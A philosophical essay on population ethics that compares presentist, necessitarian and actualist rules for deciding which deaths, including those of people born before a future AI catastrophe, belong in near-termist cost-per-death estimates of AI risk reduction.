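# Whose deaths count in near-termist AI risk estimates: presentist, necessitarian and actualist rules

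## The question: do people born before the catastrophe count?

Near-termist accounting estimates the value of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting the deaths it would cause in the coming decades, leaving out the value of all the generations that might have followed. Its appeal is that billions of deaths look bad enough on their own, whatever one thinks about humanity's distant future. But the number of deaths counted depends on the moral question of whether to include people who do not exist yet but will be alive when the catastrophe comes.

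If an AI catastrophe kills everyone on Earth in 2046, the dead will include a woman who is 30 today, in 2026, and a child born in 2040. An estimate made in 2026 should clearly count the woman, but it is harder to say whether it should count the child. By 2046 he is as real as she is, and at six he has more of his life left to lose than she has at 50. But he does not exist in 2026, when somebody has to decide whether to spend the money, and some of the moral views that make near-termist accounting attractive give no weight to people who do not exist.

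### The formula, and why people use it

The calculation is short. Let Δp be the drop in the probability of catastrophe that a project achieves, D the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause, and C the cost of the project. Then:

deaths averted per dollar = (Δp × D) / C

Δp is the absolute drop in probability. A project that removes one hundredth of a 1% risk lowers the probability from 1% to 0.99%, so Δp is 0.0001. Suppose a project does that to the 2046 catastrophe for $900 million. Suppose also, using round numbers for easy arithmetic, that 9 billion people will be alive in 2046 and that 2 billion of them, like the child, will have been born after 2026. Two analysts who agree about every fact can still reach different estimates. An analyst who counts all 9 billion gets 900,000 deaths averted in expectation, at $1,000 each, while one who leaves out the 2 billion gets 700,000, at about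 $1,290 each.

A gap of that size would rarely change a decision by itself, since nobody knows Δp to within 30%. But the gap grows the later the catastrophe comes. If it comes in 2100, most of the people it kills are not alive today.

Several authors have published estimates of this kind. One is the economist Charles Jones, whose paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025) sets the value of future generations to zero in its baseline. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, give two reasons for leaving those generations out, both with democratic governments in mind. First, the argument from future generations assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if they never existed, and many people reject that premise. Second, if an enormous number of future lives depends on humanity's survival, the argument implies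 that extreme sacrifices by people alive now are worth making for minuscule cuts in the risk, and voters would not tolerate a government that acted on this. The forum essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* adds the tactical reason that appealing to the far future starts a dispute about whether anyone can foresee effects on the year 30,000, when the question worth arguing about is whether everyone is likely to die soon.

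These are sensible reasons not to base an argument on lives that might never begin. But they don't justify excluding the child of 2040, because his life does begin and the catastrophe ends it.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Other people leave later generations out on principle. The philosopher Jan Narveson stated the principle in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Greaves restates it as a Neutrality Principle, which holds that adding a person to the world without changing anyone else's well-being makes the world neither better nor worse.

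Narveson argued for the idea some years before he found the slogan. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he imagines a country called Fervia whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king then annexes a city of extremely happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier, because the king has only changed who counts as a Fervian. Narveson thinks that people make the same mistake when they say that having a happy child increases happiness. Side effects aside, the birth makes nobody else happier. It doesn't make the child happier either, because there was no earlier, less happy child to compare him with.

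The philosopher John Broome describes a couple who could have a child whose life would be good, but who stay childless because they expect to be a little better off that way. Few people think the couple act wrongly. Broome points out that this is because most people see no reason to have the child in the first place, not because they think the couple's comfort outweighs such a reason. Broome (2005) calls this view the intuition of neutrality and says that he shares it.

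Views built on this intuition are called person-affecting views. On these views, what matters is how people fare, and adding a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Many of them start from the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody.

The main rival is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of added people. Creating a person who lives happily for fifty years is then just as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists (Lewis 2018, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*). Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, illustrates the difference this makes with a donor who has $4,500. One charity would use the money to save a child from malaria, and the child would live another 70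 good years. Another charity works on nuclear risk, and the donor thinks the gift would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival means a future of 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, so on the total view it does ten times as much good. A defender of a person-affecting view can answer that the child exists now and will exist whatever the donor does, whereas almost all of those 10¹⁷ people need never exist.

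Even so, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), who are critical of person-affecting views, accept in *Population Ethics* that proponents of these views would still see some value in reducing extinction risk, because doing so makes people alive today less likely to die. Near-termist accounting is an attempt to measure that value.

The child of 2040 resembles the child who has malaria, because he will have a life and something will cut it short. He also resembles the child whom Broome's couple never have, because he does not exist when the decision is made. Narveson's slogan was about whether to create people, and it does not address what anyone owes now to a person whom somebody else will create in fourteen years.

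Narveson's later writing is ambiguous on this point. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he argues that society may interfere with people's decisions about having children only to prevent harm to actual persons, "alive, breathing, and acting now (or at any rate in their lifetimes)." The first half of that phrase excludes the child born in 2040, but the parenthesis might include him, and a footnote allows that some of the persons concerned may live in the future.

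### What a death takes away

A near-termist estimate treats each death as a loss to the person who dies. The usual explanation is that dying is bad for someone because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had. The comparison is between a shorter and a longer life for the same person.

Lewis builds this into his figures. In 2018 the average age of the world's population was 38 and life expectancy was 70.5 years, so if everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years of life across 7.6 billion people. He calls the 32.5-year average very naive, and it is probably too low, because people who have reached 38 can expect to live past the average at birth.

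The child and the 30-year-old weigh the same in a count of deaths, but the child matters more when the analyst counts life-years. If both would have lived to 80, the catastrophe takes 30 years from her and 74 from him, so he weighs about two and a half times as much as she does. The difference is noticeable even over a short period. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. The rest would go to children under ten.

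People alive now also lose fewer years of life if the catastrophe comes later. Jones values the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old American's life at $10 million. If the risk arrives ten years from now, only 30 of those years remain, so he lowers the figure to $7.5 million. This adjustment doesn't apply to people born shortly before the catastrophe, who would lose nearly their whole lives however late it came.

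Deprivation also explains why dying at six differs from never being conceived. A child who dies at six loses the rest of his life, whereas nobody's life is cut short when two people never have a child. Epicurus, by contrast, held that death is nothing to the person who dies, since that person is no longer there to suffer it. Anyone who agrees with him will want to discount these estimates heavily, but the discount would apply equally to the child and the 30-year-old, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

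### Three groups and three rules

Some notation will keep the groups apart. Let T be the date of the catastrophe.

- S(T), the present survivors, is the number of people alive now who are still alive at T.
- B(T), the people born in between, is the number of people born after now who are alive at T.
- N(T) = S(T) + B(T) is the whole population at T.

The 30-year-old is counted in S(2046), and the child is counted in B(2046). If the catastrophe happened today, B would be zero and S would equal the whole world population. As T moves later, S can only fall, because people alive now die of other causes. After roughly 120 years, S is close to zero and N is almost entirely B. Today's world population equals neither S(2046) nor N(2046), because it includes people who will die of other causes before 2046 and leaves out people born between now and then, such as the child.

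These numbers all exclude, by design, people who would be born only if the catastrophe did not happen. If a girl would otherwise be born in 2060, the catastrophe prevents her from ever existing rather than killing her. On the total view, her missing life is a loss, and such losses across all the generations after hers add up to nearly the whole case for preventing extinction.

"Future people" and "future generations" can cover both her and the child of 2040, so a writer who sets aside future generations, meaning people like the girl, can easily drop the child without noticing. It is just as easy to include the child by mistake in an argument about beings that exist now. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Ethics of existential risk* describes a near-termist or person-affecting argument on which a catastrophe would cut short the life of every living moral patient (every being whose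 interests matter morally), and it bases that argument on concern for beings that exist at present. Those are the same beings if the catastrophe comes tomorrow, but if it comes in 2046, the dead in the example above include some 2 billion people who don't exist at present.

The line between the child and the girl can also move. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan observes that someone who is merely possible while an agent is deliberating becomes a future person once the agent decides to create them, and becomes merely possible again if the agent reconsiders.

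Person-affecting views therefore have to say whose lives matter. In *Week 3* of her seminar notes on population ethics, Greaves asks what "already" means if morality concerns only the people who "already" exist. There are three main answers.

- **Presentism:** only people alive at the moment of choice count. (The word also names a theory about the nature of time, which is a separate matter.)
- **Necessitarianism:** only people who will exist whichever available option is chosen count.
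- **Actualism:** everyone who does or will in fact exist counts, and people who never exist do not.

All three rules count the 30-year-old, because she is alive now and no decision made in 2026 can change the fact that she has existed. Presentism excludes the child because he has not been born in 2026, so under this rule the estimate for 2046 should use S(2046). Actualism includes him because, in the case as described, he does live for six years and then die. Necessitarianism includes him only if he would have been born whichever option people chose in 2026. This condition is stricter than it sounds, because small changes in the timing of conception change which child a couple has.

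## Presentism: counting only people alive now

Presentism is the easiest of the three rules to apply, because an analyst needs only the current population and a table of death rates. The death toll of a catastrophe at time T is S(T), the number of people alive when the choice is made who would still be alive just before the catastrophe. For a choice made in 2026 and a catastrophe in 2046, that is roughly 7.0 billion people. A 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on when to build superintelligence likewise considers only people who already exist.

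### What the rule says

In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) defines strict presentism as the view that one outcome is better than another if it is better with regard to the welfare of present people, and that two outcomes are equally good if present people fare the same in both. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the welfare of different people, so adding up deaths or life-years is a further choice. If two futures differ only in whether the child of 2040 dies at six or at eighty, a strict presentist in 2026 has to call them equally good.

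Presentism has two milder versions. An asymmetrical presentist counts good lives only if they belong to present people, but counts all bad lives. This version still doesn't count the child's life, because six happy years are a good life. A soft presentist gives future people some weight, but less than present people.

In metaphysics, "presentism" is the thesis that only present things exist, so in 2026 neither Julius Caesar nor a child who will be born in 2040 exists. The rival thesis, eternalism, is that past, present and future things are all equally real. Neither thesis determines who counts morally. A metaphysical presentist can still believe that a child will be born in 2040, that a catastrophe will kill that child, and that this is a reason to act today. An eternalist can think that the child is real but that nobody in 2026 owes the child anything.

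Applying the rule also requires deciding when someone starts to count as alive. Birth is a convenient starting point because demographers count births, and S(T) and B(T) use it. But it excludes the baby of a woman who is eight months pregnant in 2026, and she could reasonably question that. About 130 million children are born each year, so roughly 100 million who will be born in the next nine months have already been conceived. Counting from conception would therefore add a little over 1% to the 7.0 billion. Some philosophers think that full moral status begins only with self-awareness, some time after birth. Counting from the second birthday would remove about 250 million infants.

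These adjustments are small because most of the people in B(2046) are excluded under any of the three lines. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit keeps the status of the fetus out of a comparison between two medical programmes by supposing that neither could begin for a year, so that none of the children they would help has been conceived at the time of choosing. Similarly, a child born in 2040 has not been conceived in 2026.

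### The argument that the unborn are no one

The usual argument for presentism is short:

1. An act is bad only if it is bad for someone.
2. People who are not yet born are no one.
3. So an act is bad only if it is bad for someone alive at the time of the act.

The forum post *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* attributes this reasoning to critics of longtermism and states explicitly that their "someone" must exist when the act takes place.

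Some philosophers reject the idea that whatever is bad must be bad for someone. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines Clare, who can either conceive a child now who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Not waiting is worse for no one, because the first child would have a life worth living and would otherwise never exist. Parfit still thinks the outcome is worse if she doesn't wait.

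But the argument fails even for somebody who disagrees with Parfit about Clare, because "no one" can mean either that a person does not exist yet or that the person will never exist. The girl who would have been born in 2060 will never exist if the catastrophe prevents her birth, so it is not bad for her. The child of 2040 does not exist yet, but he will, and the catastrophe is bad for him when it kills him at six.

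A presentist could make the argument valid by changing the premise to "an act is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists when the agent acts", but that premise is presentism itself. People who found the original premise attractive probably thought that badness requires a victim, which the child is.

Arrhenius makes the same point with a small example. Suppose Peter would have a welfare of 10 in outcome A and 5 in outcome B, and nothing else differs. If an outcome is better whenever it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, A is better than B, whether Peter is alive now or will be born next century. A strict presentist has to rank the two outcomes equally if Peter is a future person. The person-affecting restriction therefore conflicts with presentism in this case and does not entail it. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status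 of Potential People*, suspects that much of the restriction's appeal comes from a weaker thought, that outcomes differ in value only if they differ in some human good. Dying at six rather than at eighty clearly involves such a difference.

Perhaps the presentist is worried about wronging people, and thinks we can't wrong future people in 2026 because they don't exist yet. The philosopher Campos identifies a similar difficulty with the rights of future people. If an act affects people who live long after the agent, the agent can have the duty at one time and they can hold their rights at another. This is a puzzle for theories of rights, but it's hard to see why the gap in time should cancel the duty. A builder who puts faulty wiring into a school wrongs the pupils who die in the fire, including any born after he finished the job.

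### Better reasons for putting the living first

A more promising defence appeals to special duties. People owe more to their own children than to strangers' children, and perhaps they also owe more to their contemporaries than to future people. One basis is reciprocity. People alive in 2026 work for one another, obey shared laws and can hurt one another, whereas somebody born in 2300 can do nothing for them or to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this as a permanent asymmetry of power between living people and remote future generations.

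The word "remote" does not fit the child of 2040. If the catastrophe of 2046 doesn't happen, he and the woman who is 30 today will share the world for some thirty years, and his taxes may pay for her care when she is 80. A moral code for people who can help and harm each other therefore includes him. Special duties also usually add to what people owe everyone. A mother may feed her own children first, but she may not leave poison where the neighbours' children will find it. So this defence supports giving the 30-year-old extra weight, but not giving the child none.

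Governments spend the taxes of present citizens and answer to present voters, which may seem to give them a stronger obligation to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley rely on this relationship when they ask what a democratic government could justify spending. But the relationship is with citizens, so if it excludes a child born in 2040, it also excludes foreigners who are alive today. The toll for an American official is then the American part of S(T), a few per cent of the 7.0 billion. In practice, governments also plan towns, reservoirs and railways for people who are not born yet, and voters rarely object.

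People alive now also care about their descendants, and a presentist can count that concern. If the woman hopes to have children, the prospect of their dying young is bad for her now. But the child still counts only to the extent that someone alive in 2026 cares about him, and in an extinction his parents die with him, so there is no later grief to add.

These defences lead most naturally to a mixed view, on which people born later count, but less than present people. If each person born between now and T has weight w, the toll becomes S(T) + w × B(T). In the earlier example, B(2046) is 2 billion, so with w at one half the toll is 7 billion + ½ × 2 billion = 8 billion.

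Arrhenius discusses one such view, the economist Partha Dasgupta's suggestion that the living standards of existing people count for twice those of potential people. Potential people include both the child of 2040 and the girl of 2060, so both get half weight. If survival would mean 10¹⁷ future lives, halving their weight leaves the equivalent of 5 × 10¹⁶, which still far outweighs 7 billion present deaths. A near-termist who wants a mixed view has to give weight to people who will be born before the catastrophe and none to people who would be born after it. Presentism gives no reason for that distinction, so the reason has to come from actualism or necessitarianism.

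Arrhenius also objects that Dasgupta's version doesn't avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. If a million present people have a welfare of 100 each, and their welfare counts double, it totals 200 million. A future of just over 200 million people with a welfare of 1 each therefore ranks higher, even if the original million are among them and have lost nearly all their welfare.

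### Broken glass and timed bombs

Presentism looks worst when an act causes harm long afterwards. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) supposes that he leaves some broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and that a hundred years later it wounds a child. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference that the child does not exist when he drops the glass: "Remoteness in time has, in itself, no more significance than remoteness in space." Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a person is not excused by the distance.

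Parfit's other examples vary the delay between act and harm. A technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. A landowner sets a man-trap that maims a five-year-old ten years later. This victim resembles the child of 2040 because he had not been conceived when the landowner set the trap. In the technician's case, Parfit stipulates that the same people would have been born whatever the technician did. The example therefore concerns only the delay, and not the separate question of whether an act can harm someone who owes his existence to it.

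A strict presentist has to say that the child's injury is no objection to leaving the glass in the wood. She might answer that the glass is dangerous immediately, so concern for people walking there now is enough to condemn leaving it. She would be right, and this may explain why the case troubles presentists less than it should. But that answer fails for an example Lewis mentions, a bomb with a 1,000-year timer. If the timer is reliable, nobody alive today is in any danger.

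Under strict presentism, none of the people the bomb kills count, so a presentist who could disarm it for a dollar would have no reason to do so for the victims' sake. If the timer runs for a month, planting the same bomb is mass murder. Between these two cases, the act becomes less bad as the timer gets longer, at the rate at which people alive today die of other causes. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggests that people with person-affecting sympathies would generally rather revise their view than accept that a long enough delay changes the moral character of a destructive act. That seems right, and it is a good reason to doubt that most people who like Narveson's slogan really hold strict presentism.

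### The moving "now"

The set of people alive "now" depends on the date of the decision, and each week of delay adds about 2.5 million newborns to it. Roughly 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. If about 1.3 billion of them die of other causes over the next twenty years, a presentist deciding in 2026 counts about 7.0 billion deaths in a catastrophe in 2046. A presentist deciding in 2036 counts about 8.2 billion, because about 1.2 billion children born between 2026 and 2036 will still be alive when the catastrophe happens. The catastrophe kills the same people in both cases, and a presentist deciding the day before it would count all of them.

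On the 2036 count, the $900 million project costs about $1,100 per death averted instead of $1,290. Lewis notes that spending a billion dollars ten years from now is less attractive than spending it today to someone who considers only people existing now, because some of the people it would protect will have died and, to that person, their replacements have little moral relevance. This fairly described a presentist's view in 2018, but a presentist who faces the same choice in 2028 will give the replacements full weight, because they will exist by then.

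Presentism makes plans unstable. Suppose an official knows in 2026 that a shelter will be ready in 2036 and will have room for either 10 million adults or 15 million children under ten. None of the children exists in 2026, so as a presentist she plans to admit the adults. By 2036 the children are alive, and she abandons the plan and admits them instead, although her values haven't changed and she has learned nothing unexpected. Worse, if she foresees this in 2026, she has a reason to spend money on a law that will stop her from changing the plan, and in 2036 she'll have a reason to spend more money on getting around that law.

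The official can reply that the world changed while her values stayed the same. A couple with no child in 2026 owe nothing to one. If they have a child by 2036, they owe her a great deal, and nobody accuses them of inconsistency. On this view, duties to a person begin when that person exists. The reply has some force, but a couple expecting a baby buy the cot before the birth because they treat the child's future needs as a reason to act now. The official instead treats the children's future claims as something to guard against.

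Another reply is to plan with foresight, by predicting what the presentist of 2036 will choose and picking the best action for 2026 given that choice. Dasgupta's theory includes such a procedure, which works backwards from the last choice to the first. Arrhenius notes that it is meant to handle inconsistencies over time. It would stop the official from writing plans that she is bound to abandon, but she would still want to restrict her own later choices. Alternatively, she could count only people alive in 2026, whenever she makes a decision. Her plans would then be consistent, but in 2046 she would ignore everyone under twenty.

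A comment under Lewis's essay suggests that caring only about one's contemporaries may be self-defeating. If the people of 2026 neglect dangers that mainly threaten people born later, and the people of 2046 and 2066 do the same, each generation lives with the risks its predecessors left. All of them might be better off if each generation looked after the next.

### Arrhenius's objections

Arrhenius tests presentism with the case of a country choosing an energy policy. The policy would make present people slightly better off, but its waste would make future people miserable. Without the policy, different people would live in the future, and their lives would be very good. A strict presentist has to favour the policy however many miserable people there would be, because she counts only the small gain to present people. Most people would reject that verdict. Other person-affecting views also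 have trouble with the case, because the miserable people would not exist without the policy, and Arrhenius uses versions of it against several of these views.

His other main objection applies only to views that ignore some of the people an act affects. Strict presentists must say that a future population in misery is just as good as a future population of the same size in bliss, since neither contains anyone alive today. A presentist might answer that people only ever choose between whole futures, all of which include the present population, and that if everybody is better off in one of them, present people are too, so presentism gives the right answer. Arrhenius replies with an act that affects only people who will live 300 years from now and makes them much better off. Present people fare the same either way, so a presentist has to be indifferent, although the act helps many people and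 harms nobody.

Asymmetrical presentism avoids some of this, because misery counts whenever it occurs. But the good lives of future people still count for nothing. Arrhenius points out that any improvement for one person whose life is bad could therefore outweigh any loss of happiness among any number of future people, as long as their lives stay worth living. This version also ignores the harm done to a future child by the glass in the wood, because a child with a scarred foot still has a life well worth living, as does a child who dies at six after a happy start.

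### Killing people and replacing them with happier ones

Presentists have a much stronger position on proposals to kill living people and replace them with happier beings, which the total view allows in principle. The forum essay *Repugnance and replacement* works through a case with artificial minds, giving each individual's lifetime welfare in three possible futures.

| Future | 8 billion people alive now | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
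|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | none |
| A+ | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each |
| B | 10 each, because they die early by violence | none | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |

Future B contains more than fifty times as much welfare as A+, so the total view favors it, and according to the essay, several person-affecting views do too. A presentist prefers A+ because the people alive now do best there. She ranks B last, however much happiness it would bring to new beings. Many people drawn to person-affecting views want existing people to be protected in this way.

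The essay still finds A+ hard to accept, because its 10 trillion minds serve humans and have lives barely worth living, when in B the same minds would have been happier than any human. Once they exist, they could fairly complain that the people who chose A+ favoured themselves. The essay leans towards a version of Dasgupta's view that picks A, where the servants never exist and so have nothing to complain about.

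The protection also lasts only as long as the 8 billion people alive at the moment of choice, because it covers nobody else. If a group in 2026 set up machines to kill and replace everyone on Earth in 2150, after everyone alive in 2026 had died, a strict presentist would object no more to the plan than to the bomb with the thousand-year timer.

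## Necessitarianism: counting people who will exist whatever we choose

Necessitarianism counts people who will exist whatever we choose, regardless of when they are born. A necessitarian can therefore object to leaving broken glass in a wood, even if a child first steps on it in a hundred years, because the same child will exist and walk there either way.

### The rule, with three people

Suppose a government in late 2026 can either spend $900 million on the safety project from the earlier example or leave the money unspent. The rule treats three people as follows.

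- The woman who is 30 already exists, so she counts.
- Ben's mother is three months pregnant when the government decides. He will be born in 2027 whether or not the project goes ahead, so he counts too.
- Chloe will be born in 2040 if the project goes ahead, because her parents are engineers who meet while working on it. Otherwise they never meet. Chloe is a contingent person, someone who exists under some options and not under others, so she doesn't count.

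A presentist who starts counting at birth would count only the woman. An actualist would also count Chloe if the project goes ahead, because she would then actually live. Arrhenius notes that everyone alive now is a necessary person and every necessary person is an actual person, though neither claim holds in reverse. The necessitarian toll therefore can't be lower than the presentist toll or higher than the actualist one.

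The philosopher Peter Singer uses the same test in what he calls the prior existence view. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) defines this as the view that one should maximise the utility of beings whose existence is a given before the decision. He explains that these beings need not exist yet, as long as they will exist whatever we decide, so the view is not presentist despite its name. It is a utilitarian theory of what to maximise, whereas necessitarianism only settles whose welfare to consider. A necessitarian could give priority to the worst off, or refuse to kill one person to save two.

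Comparativism is easier to confuse with necessitarianism. A strict comparativist compares outcomes two at a time and, in each comparison, counts only the people who exist in both. With two options, this gives the same answer as necessitarianism. But suppose the government could also fund a larger version of the project, and Chloe would be born then too. A comparativist counts her when comparing the two versions with each other, but a necessitarian never does, because she wouldn't exist if the government kept the money.

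Comparing outcomes in pairs can produce a circle. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, describes three outcomes, each of which contains two out of three people. With illustrative welfare levels, the case looks like this:

| Outcome | Xavier | Yusuf | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| B | does not exist | 10 | 5 |
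| C | 5 | does not exist | 10 |

Only Yusuf exists in both A and B, and he does better in B, so B beats A. By the same reasoning, C beats B because of Zoe, and A beats C because of Xavier. Necessitarianism avoids this cycle by counting the same people in every comparison, those who exist in all the options. Here nobody exists in all three, so the rule ranks the options equally, and would do so even if everyone in C were a hundred times happier.

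### How a policy changes who is born

Ben is an easy case because his mother is already pregnant. People not yet conceived are much less likely to exist under all of the government's options.

Each person grows from one egg and one of millions of sperm. Parfit argues that a child conceived even a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly have grown from a different sperm. He relies on a safer claim, that if your parents hadn't conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. After a month the egg is different too, so this claim holds even if the same egg with a different sperm would have produced the same child.

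Now suppose the government funds the project. The project hires people, some of whom move house and meet new partners. A woman who would have worked elsewhere gets home at a different hour, so she and her husband conceive a child on Thursday instead of Tuesday. That child is a different person from the one they would otherwise have had, and will have different friends and perhaps marry somebody who would otherwise have married someone else. The project also slightly changes the traffic, the news and the evenings of thousands of people unconnected to it, some of whom are about to conceive children.

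Parfit compares the spread of these effects to ripples in a pool. He thinks that one or two centuries after a community chooses between two social policies, none of its members would have been born under the other policy. He asks how many of us would still have been born if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

The identities of newborns change sooner than those of the population as a whole, which includes people conceived before the effects arrived. We can only guess how much sooner. News of a worldwide ban on large AI systems would reach most phones within a day and might alter nearly every conception within months. The effects of a little-publicized $900 million project might take years to reach parents on the other side of the world. Even so, almost every baby born in 2040 would probably be someone else if the government had chosen differently. That includes the child of 2040,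 even if his parents have never heard of the project. Lewis's estimate has met the same objection.

### Two death tolls

If necessitarians take their rule literally, the toll is:

strict toll = S(T) + people already conceived + people conceived before the effects reach their parents

As before, people already conceived add about 0.1 billion. The size of the last group depends on how fast the effects spread. If they spread evenly over five years, about half of the children conceived in that time, or roughly 0.3 billion, would have been born either way, and the strict toll for a catastrophe in 2046 is 7.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 7.4 billion. If the effects reach everyone within a few months, that toll is about 7.1 billion, barely above the presentist 7.0 billion. For a catastrophe in 2150, the strict toll is close to zero.

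One reason to leave out people whose existence depends on the choice is that a decision that leads to their early deaths may not be worse for them. Suppose the government does not fund the project, the catastrophe happens, and a boy born in 2040 dies at six. Funding the project would not have saved him, because his parents would have had a different child and he would never have lived. If his six years were happy, the decision not to fund the project was not worse for him.

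Many people would read the rule more loosely, taking "people who will exist whatever we choose" to mean whoever will be alive at the time. About 9 billion people will be alive in 2046 whatever the government does in 2026, and a catastrophe that year would kill them, whoever they are. The toll on this reading is therefore N(2046), or 9 billion, and the $900 million project costs $1,000 per death averted, compared with $1,220 to $1,270 on the strict reading.

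### Counting whoever will be here

An analyst can defend the loose reading by matching people across the options. She pairs each child born in 2040 if the project goes ahead with a counterpart born in 2040 if it doesn't, and compares how the two fare. The principle Arrhenius calls Neutrality supports this, because under it two outcomes are equally good if everyone in one has a counterpart with the same welfare in the other. Comparativists reject Neutrality because they care whether the counterparts are the same people.

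Two cases that Singer takes from Parfit make the matching attractive. In one, a pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would prevent her child from having a disability. In the other, a woman could avoid having a child with the same disability by waiting three months to conceive, but she doesn't wait. Their choices seem equally wrong. But only the pregnant woman makes a particular child worse off, so only her choice is wrong on the strict reading, whereas the two cases are treated alike on the loose reading.

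Another defence appeals to concern for whoever fills a role. Someone planning a school that will open in 2040 can care about its pupils without knowing who they will be. Parfit applies this thought to a 14-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a baby now or in several years. We might tell her that having a baby now would be worse for "her child", meaning whichever child she has. Parfit accepts that the words can have this sense, but he doubts that they then express the familiar worry about harming someone. He compares the case to a general who makes sure "his side" always wins by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, which shows no military skill. Similarly, a girl who waits makes "her child" better off by having a different child.

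So a loose necessitarian needs a new principle. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This would work for 2046, provided that the project hardly affects how many people are alive. But the total view also implies it, so a loose necessitarian who adopts it gives up much of what separated the two views.

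Parfit also gives a practical reason for ignoring identities. Most choices unpredictably affect who is born, so he thinks we can usually treat them as if the same people would exist either way. This works for Parfit because he thinks nothing important depends on who the people are, but a necessitarian disagrees. The government can predict that the project will replace nearly all the children who would otherwise be born, even though it can't predict which ones.

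The loose reading has other problems. If the population in 2046 is 9.0 billion under one option and 8.8 billion under the other, 200 million people in the larger population have no counterparts in the smaller one. The natural solution is to count 8.8 billion, but we then have to choose which 200 million to leave out, and the choice matters if some lives are much better than others. Using counterparts also weakens the protection that presentism gives people alive now against being killed and replaced. If it is enough that somebody fills each place in the world of 2100, happy artificial minds could fill the places of the people they killed. A loose necessitarian can insist that people who already exist are not replaceable in this way, but then has to explain why a boy born in 2040 would be replaceable.

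### Adding an option that nobody should choose

Under either reading, the toll depends on which options are considered. Suppose a minister calculates a toll of 9 billion for 2046 under the loose reading. An adviser then tells her that the government could also license a reckless AI system, which would start up in 2030 and might kill everyone. If it did, nobody would be conceived after that. People who would be conceived later under the other options are no longer guaranteed to exist under every option, so they become contingent and the rule stops counting them.

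The people who still count are those alive in 2026 and those born before the system starts up, and about 0.5 billion of the second group would still be alive in 2046. The loose toll falls from 9 billion to about 7.5 billion, and the cost of the safety project rises from $1,000 to $1,200 per death averted, although the catastrophe of 2046 would kill as many people as before. The project looks worse only because the minister could license the reckless system, which she has no intention of doing. If she could also kill everyone immediately, the toll would fall to S(2046), the same as the presentist's.

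The minister could leave out options that no sane government would take, but then the death toll depends on which options she considers. Another minister who thought of fewer options would get a higher toll.

Arrhenius answers a similar objection to soft comparativism, which counts everyone's welfare but gives more importance to people who exist in both outcomes. The objection is that adding an option can make one outcome worse than another when the two were equally good before. Arrhenius replies that we can treat an outcome as partly defined by its alternatives, so adding an option creates new outcomes and avoids a contradiction. He adds that people need to know which outcomes are available to follow any theory on which they should choose the best one.

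The necessitarian can use both replies, but they don't help the minister much. On the total view, she also has to know her options, in case she has missed a better one. But once she has ranked two projects, finding a terrible third option gives her no reason to change that ranking.

### When the options are gambles

The project only changes the probability of a catastrophe, so neither of the government's original options determines who will live. The phrase "people who will exist whichever option is chosen" can therefore be interpreted in at least two ways.

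"People who will exist whatever we choose" could mean people who exist in every possible result of every option. Hardly anyone not yet born would qualify, because a nuclear war or an asteroid could conceivably kill everyone next year whatever the government does about AI. Even Ben's birth is not certain. On this reading, the toll is again S(T).

"People who will exist whatever we choose" could also mean people who have the same probability of existing under each option. Seen from 2026, any given combination of egg and sperm has a tiny chance of becoming a child in 2040, and the government has no reason to think that this chance is higher with the project than without it. The chances of all the possible children add up to the number of children the government expects to be born, so this interpretation gives a toll of N(T). It excludes the girl who might be born in 2060, because the project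 makes humanity slightly more likely to survive 2046 and so makes her slightly more likely to exist. This interpretation might therefore suit a near-termist who wants to count people born before the catastrophe and ignore everyone born after it.

Under this interpretation, a tiny difference in risk can exclude many people. If the project also lowers the risk of a catastrophe in 2035 by one in ten thousand, everyone who might be conceived after 2035 is slightly more likely to exist with the project, so the rule excludes them all. A sensible repair would weight each possible person by their lowest probability of existing under any option. The loose toll would then hardly change. The repair would also help the minister, because if the reckless system had a 10% chance of killing everyone in 2030, people conceived later would count for nine tenths instead of nothing.

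Some future people whom the strict reading excludes may also count once we consider probabilities. According to a summary by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2020), in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, the philosopher Melinda Roberts holds that many of the hardest cases about people's identities involve claims about probability. She concludes that, given the probabilities, the choices we consider wrong do make things worse for particular people. Before the government decides, the boy of 2040 has the same tiny chance of existing with or without the project, but if he does exist he can expect to live longer with it, so the project improves his prospects.

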